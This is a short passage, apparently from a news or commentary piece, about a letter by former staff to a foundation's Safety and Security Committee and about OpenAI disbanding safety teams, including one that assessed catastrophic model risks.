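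Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies. They were less concerned with getting their jobs back than with whether their former colleagues would still raise problems and work openly with outside experts. This matters because the committee can halt a dangerous release only if someone tells it about the danger. In August OpenAI had already split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, the third safety group it had broken up, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Members of these teams may well have moved to similar work elsewhere in the company, but with fewer dedicated safety teams, the committee depends more on individual employees' willingness to speak up.
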